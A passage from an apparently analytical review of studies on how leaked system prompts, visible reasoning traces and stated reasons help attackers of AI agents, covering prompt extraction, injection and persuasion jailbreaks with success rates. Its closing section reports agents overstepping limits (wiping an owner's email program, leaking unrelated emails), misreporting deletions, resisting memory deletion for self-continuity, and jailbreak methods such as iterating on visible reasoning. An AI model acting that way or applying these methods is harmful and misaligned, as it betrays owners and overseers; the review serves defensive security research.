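An older extraction method became less accurate as the prompts grew longer and more structured. It also did worse when the target returned only its final answer, without its reasoning or tool calls.

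Li and colleagues then built a stronger method, ExtraHerO. It drafts the hidden prompt section by section, compares the draft with the usual structure of a system prompt, and then asks about the gaps. One test targeted a warehouse bot with three tools and a rule for when stock fell below ten units. ExtraHerO recovered every structural keyword, and its draft included the ten-unit threshold, which is the same kind of fact as the shop's $200 limit. The draft also listed duties that were not in the real prompt, such as quality control, so an attacker who relied on it would have believed some false things about the bot.

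To measure what such a draft is worth, the paper defines adversarial utility. If *θ* is the real system prompt, *θ′* is the extracted version and ASR is the attack success rate, then

adversarial utility of *θ′* = ASR with *θ′* − ASR without it.

This has the same form as disclosure gain, but the formula does not require everything else about the attack to stay the same.

Li and colleagues tested a prompt injection that tried to make the chatbot print a fixed, harmless phrase. It succeeded 13.33% of the time without an extracted prompt. They repeated the attack with prompts extracted by ExtraHerO and five earlier methods.

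| Source of the extracted prompt | Structural keywords recovered | Injection success | Adversarial utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.33% | – |
| output2prompt | 0.34% | 40.67% | 27.34 points |
| PRSA | 4.79% | 52.67% | 39.34 points |
| Direct requests | 16.53% | 54.00% | 40.67 points |
| RememberTheStart | 19.96% | 66.67% | 53.34 points |
| T-GPS | 10.38% | 70.67% | 57.34 points |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% | 63.34 points |

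The paper's text gives the smallest improvement as 6.67%, which does not match these results. The smallest gain in the table is 27.34 points.

### Knowledge or better wording

In the table, injections that used an extracted prompt succeeded up to six times as often as those that didn't, but they also used a different instruction. The attacks without an extracted prompt gave a blunt command of a well-known kind, while those with one were phrased more subtly and had the extracted text attached. Some of the rise could come from the new phrasing, or from the presence of a long passage that looked like a system prompt.

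Output2prompt recovered almost none of the structural keywords, yet attacks using its text succeeded at three times the baseline rate. This is strong evidence that something other than knowledge of the hidden instructions contributed to their success. The text may have captured a prompt's general topic, which the keyword count would miss, but the attacker can hardly have learned much about the rules from it.

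Success rates tended to rise with the share of keywords recovered, so accurate information may have helped. A straight line fitted to the six methods' results predicts a success rate of about 47% for a method that recovers no keywords. That is 33 percentage points above the baseline, or roughly half of ExtraHerO's gain. Six results are too few for a firm estimate, and differences in the length and style of the texts the methods produced could account for part of the trend.

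The experimenters could easily have added a better control by testing the new phrasing with no extracted text, and again with the system prompt of an unrelated service. The difference between the results with the unrelated prompt and those with the correct one would come much closer to measuring the gain from disclosure.

The tests on six agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers were fairer in this respect, because the two versions of the injection were nearly identical. The informed version named one of the agent's own actions where the uninformed version used a general description. Li and colleagues report that ExtraHerO's prompts made the attack much more successful overall, though less successful on one agent, BrowserUse. Knowing a tool's exact name plausibly helps the attacker, because a general description leaves the agent to work out which action the attacker means.

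However, ExtraHerO recovered 77% of the keywords from one of these agents and 4% from another, and the older methods mostly recovered none. An attacker who has to extract the prompt also needs many messages to do so before starting the real attack. If the prompt has leaked publicly, the attacker doesn't need those messages. Otherwise, a fair comparison would let an attacker without the prompt use the same number of messages for extra attempts.

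All these figures are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that revealed its code in the Nevan study, and they may not apply to models that resist both extraction and injection. Printing a harmless phrase is also a much smaller failure than paying a refund.

Alizadeh and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that better isolates the effect of what the attacker knows. They also used GPT-4o, in a simulated bank, and changed nothing in the planted message except how it addressed the model and the user.

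| How the planted message addressed them | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No names | 12.69% |
| Wrong user name | 11.1% |
| Wrong model name | 11.1% |
| Correct model name | 14.25% |
| Correct user name | 15.8% |
| Both names correct | 16.79% |

Knowing both names raised success by 4.1 points, and a wrong guess lowered it by 1.6. Differences this small could be partly due to chance, but they are what one would expect if the agent treated correct details as a sign that the message was genuine. In the ExtraHerO test, by contrast, a text with almost no correct details raised success by 27 points. That increase probably came from the wording, since false details slightly lowered success in the other experiment.

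The same paper directly supports that reading. Alizadeh and colleagues compared several standard injections that had the same goals and found that phrasing alone had a large effect on their success.

Names reveal little, and a full set of rules should be worth more. The 15-point gain in Nakash and colleagues' airline test and the 19-point gain in Nasr and colleagues' MELON test seem better guides to the value of a leaked system prompt than ExtraHerO's 63 points. However, neither the airline test nor the MELON test used a prompt that an attacker had extracted.

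### Telling the model to keep the prompt secret

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids the model from revealing it. Li and colleagues tested one on their chatbot. ExtraHerO's recovery of structural keywords fell from 49.90% to 14.60%, and direct requests fell from 13.44% to 2.67%. (The paper does not explain why the undefended figure for ExtraHerO is higher here than the 30.89% in its main test.)

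The sentence was less effective at hiding the prompt's general meaning. It lowered ExtraHerO's drafts only from 81 to 73 out of 100 on a separate measure of similarity in meaning. It also did nothing against output2prompt and PRSA, two methods that infer the prompt from the chatbot's ordinary descriptions of itself. Their keyword recovery rose slightly, though from a very low base. A chatbot that describes its job to users is bound to reveal some of its instructions.

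Wu and colleagues also found protective wording effective when they rebuilt some custom GPTs and attacked them again. In the Nevan study, every model was explicitly told to protect the code and 86% of the usable ones revealed it, but that study measured leaks differently from Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues measured the average share of a prompt that a fixed set of methods recovered, and none of those methods was designed to get around a defence. The Nevan study counted a model as failing if any technique worked once, and the attacker kept changing techniques. A secrecy instruction therefore seems to reduce casual leaks considerably but offer little protection against a persistent attacker, at least on models older than the current leading ones.

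Defenders can look for signs of extraction across repeated questions. Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard, which examines each question separately and also links similar questions within a session. A request for an agent's "guidelines" and a later request for their precise wording may each look innocent, but together they suggest extraction. Nayan and colleagues placed AdvGuard in front of several models and ran two attacks that adapt to replies. The rate of exact leaks was at most 1%, and the rate of partial word-for-word leaks was at most 9%.

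AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless queries. At that rate, a shop that receives 10,000 messages a day could block up to 340 harmless ones. The system is also designed for attackers who ask all their questions in one session, so it does not cover a customer who spreads them over several accounts. It looks for questions about instructions, so it would not necessarily detect someone who submits refund claims of different sizes.

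### How OWASP treats the risk

OWASP's 2025 entry tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If a leaked prompt exposes a password or reveals who may do what, the mistake was putting the password there or leaving permission checks to the model. OWASP recommends moving passwords and permission checks out of the prompt.

The same entry gives examples in which disclosure itself seems to do harm. In one, a banking chatbot's prompt sets a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and OWASP warns that an attacker who learns the limit could get around it. The two positions are consistent if the limit exists only in the prompt, because an attacker who knows about it can concentrate on talking the model out of it. If the bank's software enforces the limit, knowing the figure will not help an attacker exceed it.

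OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its top 10 list of LLM risks in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and Real Python both give the eighth risk as "hidden context exposure". System prompt leakage was seventh in 2025. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the security training company SecureFlag, includes retrieved policy documents and tool descriptions among its examples of hidden context. It also counts it as exposure when an attacker infers or reconstructs the context.

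The broader category fits the evidence better, since Quarkslab's client kept its system prompt secret but leaked nearly everything around it. Complete secrecy is also a less realistic goal for this category, because an agent reveals its rules by applying them. Even if a refund tool cannot pay more than $200, a customer who knows the limit could split one large claim into several small ones, and a check on each separate refund would not catch this.

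## How visible reasoning helps an attacker

A leaked system prompt shows a customer the shop's rules, but not how the agent will apply them to a particular claim. If the shop's product displays reasoning traces, a customer whose claim has just failed can read how the agent reached its decision.

### What a trace can show

The customer who asked for $340 might get a bare refusal, or one that adds that the amount is too large. The trace behind that reply might also include the $200 limit, the lack of visible damage in the photo, the fact that this is the customer's third claim in a month, and a statement that the model would have recommended approval if the photo had been clearer. A customer who read the trace would learn which rule the agent applied, what looked suspicious and how close the decision was, while a refusal that gives a reason usually reveals only the rule.

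Knowing how close an attempt came can save an attacker many further attempts. Suppose a claim has five details, the customer has two versions of each, and the agent approves the claim only if all five are acceptable. With 2^5 = 32 combinations, a customer who gets only a yes or a no will need 16 or 17 attempts on average. If the trace shows how many details were acceptable, but not which, the customer can change one detail at a time, keep the changes that raise the count, and succeed within six attempts. If the trace shows which details were unacceptable, the customer will succeed by the second attempt.

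Some systems show numerically how close an attack is to succeeding. In the deployments that *JevBreak* (2026) examines, a model chooses from a fixed list of answers, such as which team should handle a complaint, and gives a probability for each. The operator needs these probabilities to set a threshold, but an attacker who can see them can check whether the last edit helped. A reasoning trace that calls a claim "borderline" helps the attacker in the same way, but less precisely.

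Real decisions are more complicated than the five-detail example, and traces don't always describe them accurately. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), which announced that users could read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning, reports that models very often base decisions on factors they don't mention in their reasoning. An attacker who trusts such a trace will sometimes change the wrong part of the attack.

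Reasoning traces may be especially useful for prompt injection, where the attacker often has no refusal to learn from. If an agent checking on a parcel ignores text planted on the courier's page, it just finishes the task. Without the trace, the attacker can't tell whether the agent overlooked the text, judged it irrelevant or recognised it as an attack. The attacker would need to revise the text differently in each case, and the trace could show which one occurred.

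A trace also shows what a model's reasoning looks like, which an attacker can imitate. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. Among other attacks, it learned to plant text that the target mistook for its own earlier reasoning. During training, the attacking model sometimes saw a full record of what the target did after each attempt. However, this type of attack works on a wide range of models, so an attacker may not need to see a particular model's traces to use it.

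### K2 Think and Comet

Two public demonstrations have made visible reasoning look very dangerous. The first involved K2 Think, a reasoning model that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the company G42, both in the United Arab Emirates, released on September 9, 2025. Users could click on an answer to read the reasoning behind it. *UAE's new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa AI got past the model's safety rules within hours.

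SecurityWeek's *UAE’s K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features* describes how Adversa used the model's visible reasoning to get past its safeguards. Adversa made a request that the model was sure to refuse, then read the reasoning to find the internal rule behind the refusal. The next attempt accounted for that rule but failed on another, which also appeared in the reasoning. Adversa repeated this until the model complied.

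The second demonstration involved Comet, Perplexity's browser, whose agent can click, type and log in to websites for its user. In March 2026 the security company Guardio described a test in which it built a fake online pet shop and asked Comet to log in and submit a refund form. Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* reports that a program read the agent's running commentary, worked out what had made the agent suspicious, revised the page and tried again.

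Guardio made the first version of the page deliberately crude, and Comet warned that it looked like phishing. The warning about the second version was calmer and more specific. On the third attempt, Comet inspected the page more closely and still listed several concerns. On the fourth, it raised no serious objection, entered the login details and reported that it had submitted a refund form, although no such form existed. The whole process took less than four minutes.

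These cases show that attackers can use displayed reasoning, but not how much difference it makes. Both come from security vendors, who have a commercial interest in alarming results, and neither includes a control test. Nobody repeated the K2 Think attack with the reasoning hidden, so Adversa might have succeeded by reading the refusals alone. Guardio started with a page that was meant to fail, and almost any revision would have improved it. A program told only to make the page more convincing might also have needed four rounds, or it might have needed more.

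Guardio also saw more of the agent than the owner of a remote website normally would, because it intercepted the traffic between Comet and Perplexity's servers on its own machine. A scammer could do the same by installing Comet, practising on it in private and publishing only the finished page, and Guardio expects scammers to do this. But some of the feedback Guardio describes seems to have come from warnings that Comet would show any user. In that respect, the test is as much about refusals that include reasons as about reasoning traces.

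Adversa concludes from the K2 Think jailbreak that "explainability and security may be fundamentally incompatible". A single jailbreak of a newly released model is weak support for such a broad claim. Adversa also says the attack may not work on other models, because most mainstream chatbots don't display their full reasoning or state their safety rules in it.

### The same attacker with and without the trace

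In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues published the comparison that both demonstrations lack. They built 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent has tools for two unrelated kinds of work. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to get it to record vital signs, such as blood pressure, in a health tracker. The attacker can add text to the result of one tool call. The attacker's goals are mostly harmless, so the test measures whether the agent follows planted instructions rather than whether it recognises danger.

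The attacker was the team of sixteen agents described earlier, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The target model reasoned at the same high setting in both conditions, which differed only in whether the attacker could read the target's reasoning. The experiment therefore meets the requirements for measuring a disclosure gain. The results cover the first 150 queries in each scenario.

The table gives the attack resistance rates, and the disclosure gain is the difference between them. The last column shows a 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true gains reasonably compatible with a sample of 100 scenarios. It is calculated from the published rates.

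| Target model | Resistance, reasoning visible | Resistance, reasoning hidden | Disclosure gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 11% | 2 points | −7 to 11 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68% | 70% | 2 points | −11 to 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61% | 73% | 12 points | −1 to 24 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 92% | 100% | 8 points | 3 to 15 |

All four differences favour the attacker, but only the one for Gemini 4 Argon clearly exceeds chance. The usual estimate of the random error in a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from 100 scenarios, is

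√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/100 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/100).

For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this error is about 6.6 percentage points. A difference normally has to be about twice its error to stand out from chance, so the observed 12-point gap is just under the 13 points needed. If visibility made no difference, a gap of 12 points or more would still appear about 7% of the time. The 2-point gaps are far too small to be evidence of an effect by themselves.

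The formula works badly when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, but there is a simpler check for Gemini 4 Argon. The attacker succeeded in eight scenarios with the reasoning visible and in none with it hidden. If visibility made no difference, each success would be equally likely in either condition, and the chance of all eight occurring in the same one would be about 2 × (1/2)^8, or 0.8%. With four models tested, the chance of such a result for at least one of them is still only about 3%.

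Across the four models, the average gain is 6 points, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 11. If visible reasoning were useless, a gain that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Visible reasoning therefore probably helped this attacker, though the average effect could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

These calculations may understate the uncertainty because they account only for random variation among scenarios. The paper reports 11% resistance in one table and 17% in another for Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash with hidden reasoning. Either the result varies by several points between runs or one figure is a mistake. The hidden-reasoning result for Gemini 4 Argon is better supported, because two other attacking models also failed in every scenario and a separate analysis with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker found 99.1% resistance.

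There is mixed evidence on whether visible reasoning matters more against stronger targets. The two newest models show the larger gaps, and *Learning to Inject* (2026) offers a possible parallel. It describes an attacker trained with a second model that compares its attempts, which gives it more detailed feedback than success or failure. This added 2.5 points to the success rate against GPT-4.1-nano, an easy target, and 11.6 points against GPT-5-nano, where successes were rare. But with its reasoning hidden, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted nearly as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its gap was only 2 points, so either resistance isn't the whole explanation or the pattern is noise.

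In both conditions, Kurakin and colleagues also gave the attacker a score from 0 to 1 for each attempt. Calling the intended tool earned 0.4, and getting the details of the call right earned the rest. An attacker who couldn't read the reasoning could therefore still see how close each attempt had come. An attacker without such a score might gain more from reading the reasoning than these results suggest.

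The test also made attacks easier than they would be in a real product, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, such as safety classifiers.

*CoER* (2026), a larger experiment, measured how much feedback in general helps an attacker. The attacker could make up to three injections against a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, in each of 1,187 cases. It succeeded in 38.8% of them when it could see its previous attempts and how the agent had responded, and in 29.6% when it could see neither. Because all this feedback together raised the success rate by only about 9 percentage points, a single-digit gain from seeing the agent's reasoning alone seems plausible, although three attempts give the attacker little chance to use what it learns.

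Showing reasoning is also different from using it. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three open models that reason before answering with similar models that don't. Attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others. The target models and how they work differ between the two groups, so the comparison can't show what an attacker gains from reading a reasoning trace.

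### Stronger attackers and more attempts

The same paper compares visible reasoning with other advantages an attacker might have. Resistance fell much further when Gemini 4 Argon replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, with the reasoning still hidden, than when Gemini 3.8 Flash could read the reasoning. The table gives resistance rates for the same four targets. The first three columns of figures cover 150 queries, and the last covers the full budget of 320.

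| Target model | 3.8 Flash attacks, reasoning hidden | 3.8 Flash attacks, reasoning visible | 4 Argon attacks, reasoning hidden | 4 Argon attacks, reasoning hidden, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 68% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 61% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 92% | 87% | 66% |

The stronger attacker lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance by 39 points, while visible reasoning lowered it by 12. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the drops were 39 and 2 points. For Gemini 4 Argon, they were 13 and 8, and the samples were too small to show which effect was larger.

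More queries also had a large effect. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to the strongest attacker was 87% after 150 queries and 66% after 320. The attacker therefore succeeded in 13 scenarios with its first 150 queries and in another 21 with the next 170, even though the remaining scenarios were harder. This suggests that the attacking agents learned as they went, without seeing any of the target's reasoning.

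Attackers could also learn from one scenario to the next. In another test against Gemini 3.8 Flash, they started with no record of strategies that had worked before. When the record stayed empty, the target resisted 91% of attacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash and 35% of those by Gemini 4 Argon. When attackers could record each successful strategy and reuse it, resistance fell to 61% and 5%, respectively. This drop of 30 percentage points for each attacker was larger than the effect of visible reasoning in any of the four comparisons.

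*BrowseSafe++* (2026) found an even larger effect from repeated, revised attempts on browser agents. The original injections succeeded on 0.5–4% of 1,024 tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts at each task, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against the other five agents. The rates were lower, at 8% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5, when the attacker wanted the agent to change something in an application. Such a change is closer to paying a refund than a wrong answer is. These increases combine the effects of extra attempts and feedback, so they measure how much persistence helps an attacker rather than how much disclosed reasoning does.

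Human attackers also gain from persistence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

Visibility still matters, because the shop can't choose which model an attacker uses, but it can decide what its own agent displays and limit how many attempts a customer gets. The attacker's advantages might also add up. Kurakin and colleagues tested visible reasoning only with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker. A stronger model might make better use of a trace, or it might already work out most of what the trace would reveal.

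How much these gains matter also depends on the model. Attackers already succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 89 of 100 scenarios with its reasoning hidden, so hiding the trace hardly protects it. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the attacker's successes rose from none to 8 in 100 scenarios when the trace was visible. An operator who chose that model for its resistance would have good reason to care about that increase.

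### Jailbreaks on two older models

When Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning visible in February 2025, it warned that malicious users might study the reasoning to build better jailbreaks. Later that year, *AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang et al., 2025) tested an automated jailbreak on the same model and OpenAI's o4-mini. The attack normally reads the target's reasoning after a refusal, and the researchers then ran it again with the reasoning hidden.

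The tests used three standard sets of harmful requests, with 50 each in AdvBench and HarmBench and 54 in StrongReject. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table's average number of attempts covers only successful attacks.

| Target model | Requests | Success, reasoning visible | Success, reasoning hidden | Average attempts, visible | Average attempts, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | AdvBench | 100% | 96% | 1.70 | 1.86 |
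| o4-mini | StrongReject | 96.3% | 94.4% | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| o4-mini | HarmBench | 100% | 96% | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AdvBench | 96% | 92% | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | StrongReject | 94.4% | 90.7% | 1.56 | 1.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | HarmBench | 92% | 86% | 1.76 | 1.98 |

Hiding the reasoning lowered the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points. The largest drop, from 92% to 86%, is a difference of three requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. Over all 154 requests, the attack succeeded on 152 with o4-mini's reasoning visible and 147 with it hidden, and on 145 and 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The success rate fell in all six comparisons, so a small real effect is likely.

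A trace could do little to improve the attack on these models, because the attack usually succeeded on the first or second attempt and left few refusals to study. Attacks on current models fail far more often, so a trace could help an attacker more now than it did in 2025. The 8-point gain against Gemini 4 Argon is consistent with this, but that test used a different attacker, and it used prompt injections rather than jailbreaks.

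### How much protection hiding gives

Dziemian and colleagues note that the leading companies typically don't show users their models' raw reasoning. Some products show a summary instead, and operators can still keep full traces for their own staff to monitor. Hiding the trace from users can make a strong model somewhat harder to attack, judging by the evidence from Gemini 4 Argon.

Hidden reasoning doesn't always stay hidden, though. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported that they had recovered hidden reasoning from commercial services run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They responsibly disclosed the flaw before publishing.

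Hiding a trace makes it harder to read, but operators should assume it can still leak. If a customer who has seen the refund agent's reasoning can persuade it to exceed its limit, hiding the reasoning only delays that customer until the next leak. OWASP's advice to keep passwords out of the system prompt also applies here, because anything the model reads can end up in its trace. For an attacker like the one in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, it is safer to plan around the 92% resistance Gemini 4 Argon showed with its reasoning visible than the 100% it showed with its reasoning hidden.

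Hiding the trace on a website would achieve even less for models whose weights are public. The *K2 Think Tech Report* says that K2 Think's developers released the model's code and weights as well as offering it through a public website. Anyone with suitable hardware could run a copy, read all of its reasoning and practise attacks on it without the developers knowing.

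## Whether stated reasons make an agent easier to persuade

A visible trace helps an attacker decide what to change in the next attempt. A stated reason might also give the attacker something to argue against. Suppose the refund agent declines the $340 claim and explains that staff have to check large refunds for fraud. The customer can reply that staff checked this one yesterday, or that nobody could fake such a defect. An agent that describes its values may help an attacker more. If it tells customers that it cares about treating people fairly, a dishonest customer knows to complain of unfairness.

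This is plausible, and if it is true, the same persuader, with the same number of messages, should succeed more often against an agent that explains itself. That prediction could easily be wrong, because most people would think of claiming unfair treatment even if the agent gave no reasons. Some models' values are also public. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), for example, sets out the values that Anthropic intends Claude to have.

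### The Wharton studies

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and elsewhere tested whether language models can be persuaded by the same tactics as people. They used seven principles of persuasion described by one of the researchers, the psychologist Robert Cialdini.

The original study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), used 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, each asking the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. The model complied 33.3% of the time with neutral wording and 72.0% of the time when the request used one of the principles. The researchers now call the study preliminary.

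The later and larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. For each of the seven principles, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

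Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% overall.

| Principle | What it relies on | Control | With the principle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier yes | 47% | 83% | 36 points |
| Unity | Shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 points |
| Social proof | What others do | 57% | 76% | 19 points |
| Authority | Deference to experts | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% | 9 points |
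| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 points |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 points |

The most striking single result concerns unity. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, playing a human character, complied with a request about a steroid 6% of the time when it came from "a woman you have never seen before" and 66% of the time when it came from "your sister". Each version had 500 conversations, so chance can't explain the 60-point gap. But this is one of 126 such comparisons, and the average effect of unity was about a third as large.

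Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is hard to doubt. The sizes of the increases are less informative. Meincke and colleagues chose substances that models helped with only some of the time, so the 35.3% baseline isn't a typical compliance rate. They also warn against using the results to rank the principles, because so much depended on how they worded each one. The control results support this warning, since compliance with neutral prompts about the same six substances ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider gap than any principle produced.

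The increase was 16 points in 2026, compared with about 39 in 2025. Knowledge at Wharton takes this as a sign that newer models are harder to sway. That is probably right, but the two studies also used different requests and wording. The newer models' reasoning traces sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. An attacker who could read those traces would know which appeals to drop.

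None of this required the models to explain themselves. In the published examples for six of the seven principles, the appeal was in the opening message, before the model had said anything. The exception is commitment, where the model had already answered an easier request. Commitment has the largest effect in the table, and it does use the model's own output against it, but that output was an answer about chemistry, not a statement of rules or values. The control conversations had no earlier exchange, so some of the 36 points may come just from having related material in the conversation.

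### Choosing the right appeal

An attacker could still gain from a model's stated values if they showed which appeals would work on it. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model to choose among 40 persuasion techniques over a conversation. It succeeded 87.3% of the time on average against four models, and the techniques that worked differed between models. The attacker learned by trial and error which ones to use. A model's description of its values would reduce the trial and error only if it predicted the model's weaknesses, and it might not.

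One result suggests that some appeals work regardless of a model's reasoning. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), appeals to expert authority changed 97.5% of models' moral judgements, and they worked about equally well however stable the model's reasoning had been. The paper infers that such appeals bypass the reasoning. If so, an attacker using them would gain little from reading it. However, these judgements were about ethical dilemmas, where a model may defer to experts far more readily than it would drop a safety rule. *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025) found that fixed persuasion prompts, including appeals to authority, consistently performed poorly against models with strong guardrails.

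### Models that argue for several turns

In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested persuaders that could respond to a refusal, which a fixed prompt can't do. One model played a user who wanted an essay against the scientific or historical consensus, and another played the assistant. The six topics were creationism, a flat Earth, climate denial, vaccine danger, racial differences in intelligence and Holocaust denial.

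The persuader's short instructions gave the claim, the side to argue and a rough plan for five turns, with a new argument in each of the middle ones. If the assistant refused early on, the persuader was to recast the request as fiction. The persuader wrote all its messages itself. A conversation counted as a success if the assistant produced a persuasive essay in any of the five turns, even if it later took the essay back.

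Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 each played both parts. Every cell of the table covers 60 conversations, ten on each topic.

| Persuader | Target: Grok 4.20 | Target: Qwen3.5 | Target: Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 15% | 28% | 58% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 40% | 65% |

Opus persuading another copy of Opus was the most successful pairing. It produced an essay in all 30 conversations about creationism, a flat Earth and climate denial, in 9 of the 20 about vaccines and race, and in none of the 10 about the Holocaust. Across all pairings, only 1 of the 90 conversations about the Holocaust produced an essay denying it, but a third of those conversations didn't test the target because Qwen, as the persuader, refused to request the essay.

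Opus wrote the essay in 17% of its first replies, before the persuader had applied any pressure, so some of these successes involved no persuasion. The figure rose to 51% by the fifth turn. The increase could come from the arguments, the switch to fiction or simply asking again. Nogueira and colleagues did not include a persuader that only repeated the request, so the results can't separate these effects.

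The Opus persuader also came up with appeals that weren't in its instructions. In a conversation with Qwen about race and intelligence, it argued that declining to set out a view prevents readers from judging that view. This appealed to a value many models profess, as an argument based on Qwen's stated values might have, but Opus hadn't been told what Qwen valued. The argument didn't work, and Opus got no essay from Qwen on that topic in ten conversations.

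The table offers a further, rather rough check. A copy of a model should be well placed to know what that model cares about, so if such knowledge were a large advantage, models would be unusually good at persuading themselves. They weren't. Opus beat Qwen as a persuader by 7 points when the target was Opus and by 12 when the target was Qwen. It looks like a somewhat better persuader in general, with no special hold over its own copy. (A persuader might fail to use what it has in common with its target, so this is weak evidence.)

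A model sometimes explained itself and still held its position. When Opus wrote essays denying climate change, it often kept a short note saying that the essay was one-sided. The persuader asked it three or four times to remove the note. In at least five conversations, Opus gave its reasons for the note and kept it. Opus had already written the essay by then, so this was modest resistance.

The persuader's ability seems to matter a great deal. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* tested reasoning models as persuaders and, as a control, gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a model that doesn't reason before answering. Only 4 of 900 replies to DeepSeek-V3 received the highest score for harm. A persuader apparently gains little from reading a target's refusals if it lacks the ability to use them well.

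### Agents with email accounts

The conversations in these experiments lasted only a few messages. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) studied agents that ran for two weeks with their own memory, email accounts and access to a chat server. Twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The agents had wider permissions than their software's makers recommend, and the study collected cases rather than measuring how often attacks succeed.

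The case that best fits this idea involved guilt. An agent called Ash had published a post naming six researchers without asking them. One of them objected that this violated their privacy. Ash agreed that it should have asked for consent and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected that and each later offer as not enough, and Ash conceded more. It deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, showed what it had removed and finally agreed to leave the server.

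Ash's admission probably made it harder to stop, but the researcher had brought up privacy before Ash said anything about it. Ash's accounts of its own actions did more obvious damage. Ash said the record was gone when the names were still in its current conversation. A second researcher noticed, and the first used such inconsistencies to accuse Ash of lying. An accurate explanation would have given the researchers less to use against it.

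In other cases, Ash acted out of a sense of duty. It agreed to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner, then wiped its own email program to protect the secret. Its owner could no longer use the program, and the message containing the secret remained on the mail provider's server. In another case, a researcher accused Ash of a privacy breach and then said the matter was urgent. Ash apologised and handed over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher.

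Shapira and colleagues report only one case in which someone used the content of refusals. A researcher persuaded Ash to follow a shared document of rules, which the researcher could edit, and then added harmful instructions to it. Ash refused to act on them about half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded the instruction, sometimes drawing on what Ash had said, and Ash eventually complied every time. This shows that a stated reason can help an attacker, but not that the attacker needed it, since the researcher also reworded instructions without that help and could keep trying.

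In several other cases, people argued directly with an agent's stated reasons and got nowhere:

- Ash refused to send an email with a forged sender address, explaining that this is unethical and often illegal. The researcher replied that it was an experiment with no victim. Ash still refused.
- An agent called Jarvis declined to edit stored emails directly, citing ethical and technical objections. The researcher argued at some length that the system's design permitted it. Jarvis kept to its position.
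- Two agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an email from someone posing as their owner and gave their reasons. The sender offered other kinds of proof, and Doug answered that the sender controlled those too.

Even during the argument about privacy, Ash refused to delete its whole memory file, saying it would no longer exist as a coherent agent. Another agent argued that losing one's memory is not the same as dying, but Ash did not change its mind.

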